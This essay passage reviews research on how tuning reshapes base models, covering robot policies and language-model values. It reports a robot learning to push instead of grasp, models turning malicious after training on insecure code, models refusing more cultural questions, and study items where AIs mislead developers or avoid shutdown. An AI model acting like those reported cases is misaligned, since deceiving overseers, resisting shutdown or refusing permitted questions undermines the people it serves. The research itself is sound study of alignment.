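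The starting policy could probably already make these high lifts, but rarely. Its lift heights had a standard deviation of 2.9 cm, about 27 percent of the average. If they followed a bell curve, about one lift in a thousand would have reached 19.8 cm. In simulation, the starting standard deviation was about 7 percent of the average, and tuning raised the maximum height by 65 percent. That increase is more than nine standard deviations, so no realistic amount of sampling from the starting policy would have produced such a lift. More aggressive tuning in simulation lowered success by 20 to 30 percent.

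Another experiment tested how the variety of demonstrations affects tuning. The researchers trained two starting policies on 100 artificial demonstrations each, with lifts centered on 15 cm. The lifts ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. After tuning, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm with more than 85 percent success, while the other reached about 20 cm with success near 50 percent.

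The narrower starting policy was harder to move, which supports the narrowing argument in one respect. The demonstration sets were the same size, so this difference came from their variety rather than the amount of data. But both policies ended well above every lift in their demonstrations, which counts against the strict form of the third premise. PI0.5's earlier training probably included higher lifts, though, so these heights may have been absent only from this experiment's demonstrations.

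Another experiment compared PrefPI with other methods on three simulated tasks, starting from smaller diffusion policies. Each method received the same number of preference labels and could collect new ones from its latest policy. PrefPI produced the largest changes on two tasks, dropping a can farther to one side and finishing faster. A version of DPO modified for stability produced smaller changes, while DSRL and repeated imitation of preferred attempts had little effect.

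On the third task, making a detour before lifting an object, a method called FDPP produced a larger detour than PrefPI and succeeded more often. PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30 percent. FDPP learns a reward model from the preferences and then applies RL, using about twice as many attempts in total as PrefPI. The starting policy's detours had varied by only about 1 percent, so users were choosing between nearly identical ones.

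When the researchers asked only for more frequent success, repeated imitation did about as well as PrefPI. Going beyond the preferred attempts helps only when those attempts don't yet show what the user wants. All the harder tests used preferences along a continuous scale, where a user can reward a small step in the right direction, so they don't show that PrefPI could get a robot to switch from gripping a handle to gripping a rim.

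### A robot that learned to push

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL changed the kind of action a robot used. The researchers worked with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and instructions into tokens for motor commands. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to move a can to a pot. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 demonstrations in which the robot grasped the can, then applied RL with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Success rose from 28.1 to 61.2 percent, and the robot learned to push the can into place instead of grasping it, a behavior the researchers call "pushcut".

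This was possible because the reward didn't depend on how the can got there. A reward for a secure grasp would have ruled out pushing. The overall success rate doesn't separate successful pushes from better grasps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from pushing.

Although pushing was absent from the demonstrations, the starting policy may still have done it occasionally. It failed 72 percent of the time, and a failed grasp can easily knock a can sideways. If one of those accidents brought the can close enough to the pot, the attempt earned a reward and training made those movements more likely. OpenVLA-OFT's earlier training on other robot data may also have included pushing. Researchers would have to count pushes in many attempts by the starting policy to tell whether the behavior was new or just rare.

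The training settings also made rare actions easier to find. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.6, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/1.6$. A token 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only about 316 times less likely. During evaluation, the robot always chose its most likely tokens, so a behavior could appear in training but never in a test. Training also had no KL penalty and used a looser limit on how quickly rare tokens could become common. On one set of long tasks, the higher temperature raised success by about 15 percentage points and the looser limit by about 10.

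These settings could not help a policy that never succeeded. An earlier version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), describes this problem on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT started with a success rate of zero and could not begin RL. The researchers fixed this with one demonstration per task. Qu's small models similarly needed a few examples of combined operations.

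From that starting point, the researchers compared RL with further imitation on nine tasks and tested both on a tenth. Both raised success on the nine tasks above 90 percent. Further imitation usually made the robot worse at the tenth task, often reducing its success to zero. RL raised success on the tenth task in the settings tested, in one case from 43.3 to 71.8 percent. More demonstrations of a limited set of tasks can therefore narrow what a robot can do, while RL on some tasks can improve its performance on others it never practiced.

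The researchers also compared one demonstration per task with fifty. The table shows success rates on the ten long tasks and the average over all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Long tasks before and after RL | All tasks before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% → 91.7% | 48.9% → 96.9% |
| 50 | 86.5% → 98.5% | 91.0% → 99.1% |

With fifty times as many demonstrations, the robot finished RL with a higher success rate. This is evidence against the practical conclusion of the narrowing argument when the goal is to complete a task. More demonstrations could still make it harder to train the robot to do the task in a particular way, because a robot can succeed 99 percent of the time with a single strategy.

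## Whether the limit applies to values and conduct

Courtesy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests differ from mathematics in ways that affect what tuning can produce. Tuning can produce courtesy more easily than the solution to a hard math problem, because training can reward courtesy on almost any prompt. Courtesy also comes in degrees, so a judge can favor slightly warmer answers in each round, much as PrefPI's users favored slightly higher lifts.

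Honesty is harder to train because the judge has to distinguish true answers from false ones. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time and gives one plausible false answer the other 40 percent. If the judge can't tell them apart, both earn the same reward, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the same 60 to 40 split. The tuned model's honesty then depends on the base model's habits, even though the base model could already give the honest answer.

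### Common, rare and absent conduct

How much tuning has to change a model depends on how often the desired conduct appears in the data it learned to imitate. Thorough, courteous answers to questions are common. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that highly rated answers on the advice sites Stack Exchange and wikiHow suited a helpful assistant well enough to be collected automatically. They had to choose Reddit answers by hand because the most popular ones were often jokes.

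Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that being comfortable with being switched off is a trait that seldom appears in fiction, and that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models.

A rule invented after the data were collected won't appear in them. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment close to this case, in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model could already write German, so it only had to combine familiar parts, which Qu would call a composition-limited case. Many new rules of conduct are probably like this, since people can usually state them in ordinary words. If the researchers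 had used only ratings, they would have had to wait for the model to answer in German by chance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. This is close to the second premise of the narrowing argument, that tuning mostly reweights existing modes.

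To test it, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. When people compared answers to 300 prompts, they rated this model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implied. A few examples were enough to get the model to refuse some requests, but not to make it judge reliably when to refuse.

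Other researchers doubt that tuning is so shallow. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores in mathematics, coding and other skills rose roughly as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, and that post-training could help models use new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the early studies showed that superficial methods achieve some alignment but did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

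Part of the disagreement comes from vague words such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they ask for the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score with access to the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

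The hypothesis then becomes that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter programs. Post-training therefore made the ability much easier to access, even if most of it was already there. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so these results don't directly measure how superficial a model's honesty or caution is.

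A short program also doesn't mean that the model would ever show the behavior unaided. By using the model to compress text, a program can store an output of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An output with a probability of one in a million takes only 20 bits, and a kilobyte can store outputs far too improbable to find by sampling. So the hypothesis could be true of some conduct that ratings can't reinforce because the model never produces it, even though a developer might be able to describe or demonstrate it in a few lines.

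### Refusals and characters

A model can represent something as harmful without refusing to help with it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined the directions in models' internal activity that correspond to refusal and to moral judgment. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the two (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The refusal direction also had little in common with the moral judgment directions, and seemed to draw on a narrow signal of harm.

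Here tuning apparently built a connection that pretraining had not, which is some evidence against the second premise. But the base model may have refused some requests through another internal mechanism, so this doesn't prove that refusals were outside its effective support.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

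The account explains why models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the examples are evidence of a malicious character. The same answers no longer had this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because a helpful character would also give those answers.

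If this is right, the third premise, that tuning can't teach what the policy never samples, is weaker for values than for mathematics. Rewarding one trait can also produce others that training didn't target. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that models became safer after training on statements about personality, with no examples of harmful requests. One sentence in the instructions allowed the model to decline a statement, which might have accidentally taught it to refuse. The researchers removed the sentence, retrained the model and still found the improvement.

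Bad traits could spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues predict that a model trained to deny knowing its confidential instructions, instead of saying it can't share them, would become more willing to lie in general.

They are unsure how complete their account is, and say it is "very poorly understood" whether post-training only draws out what a model already has. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

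An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that tuning changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers wrote a message in which a user said they would ask a simple probability question if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The tuned model continued it with heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

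### Keeping new conduct

Tuning can bring out good conduct that later training easily removes. *Language Models Resist Alignment* tested this by training models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more of the safe responses started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off, which they interpret as a return toward the pretraining distribution.

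The initial decline became steeper as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. This could mean that scaling makes alignment harder to keep, or only that larger models learn the unsafe examples faster. The pretraining checkpoints also came from a single run, and longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage in general, as the experiments on overtraining showed.

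The paper also offers a theory in which a small disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as tuning data, the fit to the tuning data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. But the proof assumes that the model learns from all the data together, whereas developers train on the datasets one after another.

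If tuned models do drift back toward pretraining, the conduct they learned there becomes more important.

### Whether a base model should know bad conduct

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, which deliberately narrows the base model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes the final model better behaved. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, up to 25 percent of the data.

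They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity along a direction associated with toxic text. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of responses to two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data were 10 percent toxic.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
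|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The toxic posts made the base model more toxic, but every method then left it less toxic than the clean model. The difference was large for DPO and small for supervised fine-tuning. With strong steering, the clean model scored 19.8 on ToxiGen, still higher than the toxic-data model's score with weak steering. The strong steering also did more damage to the clean model's ability to predict ordinary text. More toxic data did not always help, since DPO's results were worse at 20 percent than at 10 or 15 percent.

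Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples learns to represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with less harm to everything else. As evidence, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the model had been trained with 25 percent toxic data. They also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the model trained with toxic data and 46 percent against the one trained on clean data, but with so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

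Abusive language is easy to recognize in a single sentence, but deception may not be. Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied conduct closer to deception, such as misleading developers or avoiding shutdown, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of this text. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

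Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The documents about good conduct cut the base model's share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on questions that had matching documents. The table shows the share on other questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. All the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and in the later test the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

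| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Mostly filtered out | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Bad conduct added only at the end | 67.9% | 38.1% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Good conduct added only at the end | 0.6% | 8.7% |

Documents about good conduct worked much better than filtering, but they lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

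Surprisingly, Tice and colleagues found that adding documents that show bad conduct throughout pretraining more than halved the rate of misaligned choices after tuning. Li and colleagues found something similar with toxic text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining raised the rate, but those models also saw about a tenth as many of them, so timing may not explain the difference. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind and have no clear explanation for the results.

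The questions are also a limited test of values. The ordinary base model's result was not far from the 50 percent that guessing would give. The safety examples used in tuning mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, so tuning had little chance to correct the conduct being tested. OLMo-2 7B, a released model trained without any of these documents, made the misaligned choice only 3.7 percent of the time with the same instruction, so ordinary training can evidently produce a low rate too.

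Both experiments favor a base model that has learned about bad conduct, and the second favors one that also predicts an AI will behave well. Many of the documents about good conduct show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. A model trained on them has a narrow default but can still represent the alternatives, like the image generators that drew passenger jets unless someone asked for a military plane. Filtering risks removing the alternatives as well. The effect is less clear when users disagree about what good conduct is, because a strong default toward one group's view could be hard for another group to change.

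### Differing viewpoints

A model that respects differing values must be able to express more than one of them. Preference tuning can make this harder because, as shown earlier, it can turn a majority preference into near unanimity. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which preference tuning reduced the variety of models' outputs and amplified dominant preferences.

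Their own method sets a target frequency for every successful strategy instead of favoring a single one. If the starting model uses two good strategies in a ratio of 99 to 1, the standard setting takes the square root of that ratio and aims for about 10 to 1. They tested the method on text-based games and online shopping, where a program can check which strategies succeed. To use it for viewpoints, someone would have to decide which views count as acceptable.

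Tuning can also make a model refuse more questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge. As OLMo-32B went through successive stages of tuning, it refused more of the sensitive questions, while its remaining answers became more accurate. *The Alignment Veto* concludes that tuning blocks access to this knowledge without erasing it. That is plausible, though accuracy would also rise if the model mainly refused questions it would have got wrong. Among 17 tuned models of known size, larger ones were not clearly more prone to these extra refusals.

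If the knowledge is only blocked, more tuning should be able to bring it back. In survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, tuning on a few thousand individual people's answers restored roughly human levels of disagreement, which is encouraging. But knowing what people believe is different from being able to argue for it, and none of these studies varied the amount of pretraining data. The closest evidence on scale is about stories, where larger base models produced more varied writing and variety fell after instruction tuning.

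### Unplanned behavior in robots

In robots, more imitation data may add behavior that nobody asked for. *GEN-1* (April 2026) describes a Generalist AI system that learned from more than half a million hours of recorded physical activity. With about one hour of robot data per task, it succeeded 99 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for the company's previous model.

It also improvised when a washer slipped in the robot's grip. The robot might set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. The company says these recoveries were well outside the training distribution. They were probably missing from the hour of robot data, but people may well have done similar things in the pretraining recordings.

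Generalist AI says that such behavior can be a strength or a liability, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. It gives the example of a robot shaking a bag to settle an object inside, which helps with laundry but not with eggs. An owner who sees the robot shake a bag of eggs can rate that as bad, and tuning is well suited to making it less common.

But an owner can't rate a behavior that hasn't appeared yet. If a robot does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A thousand of these robots, each doing 100 tasks a day, would do it about ten times a day.
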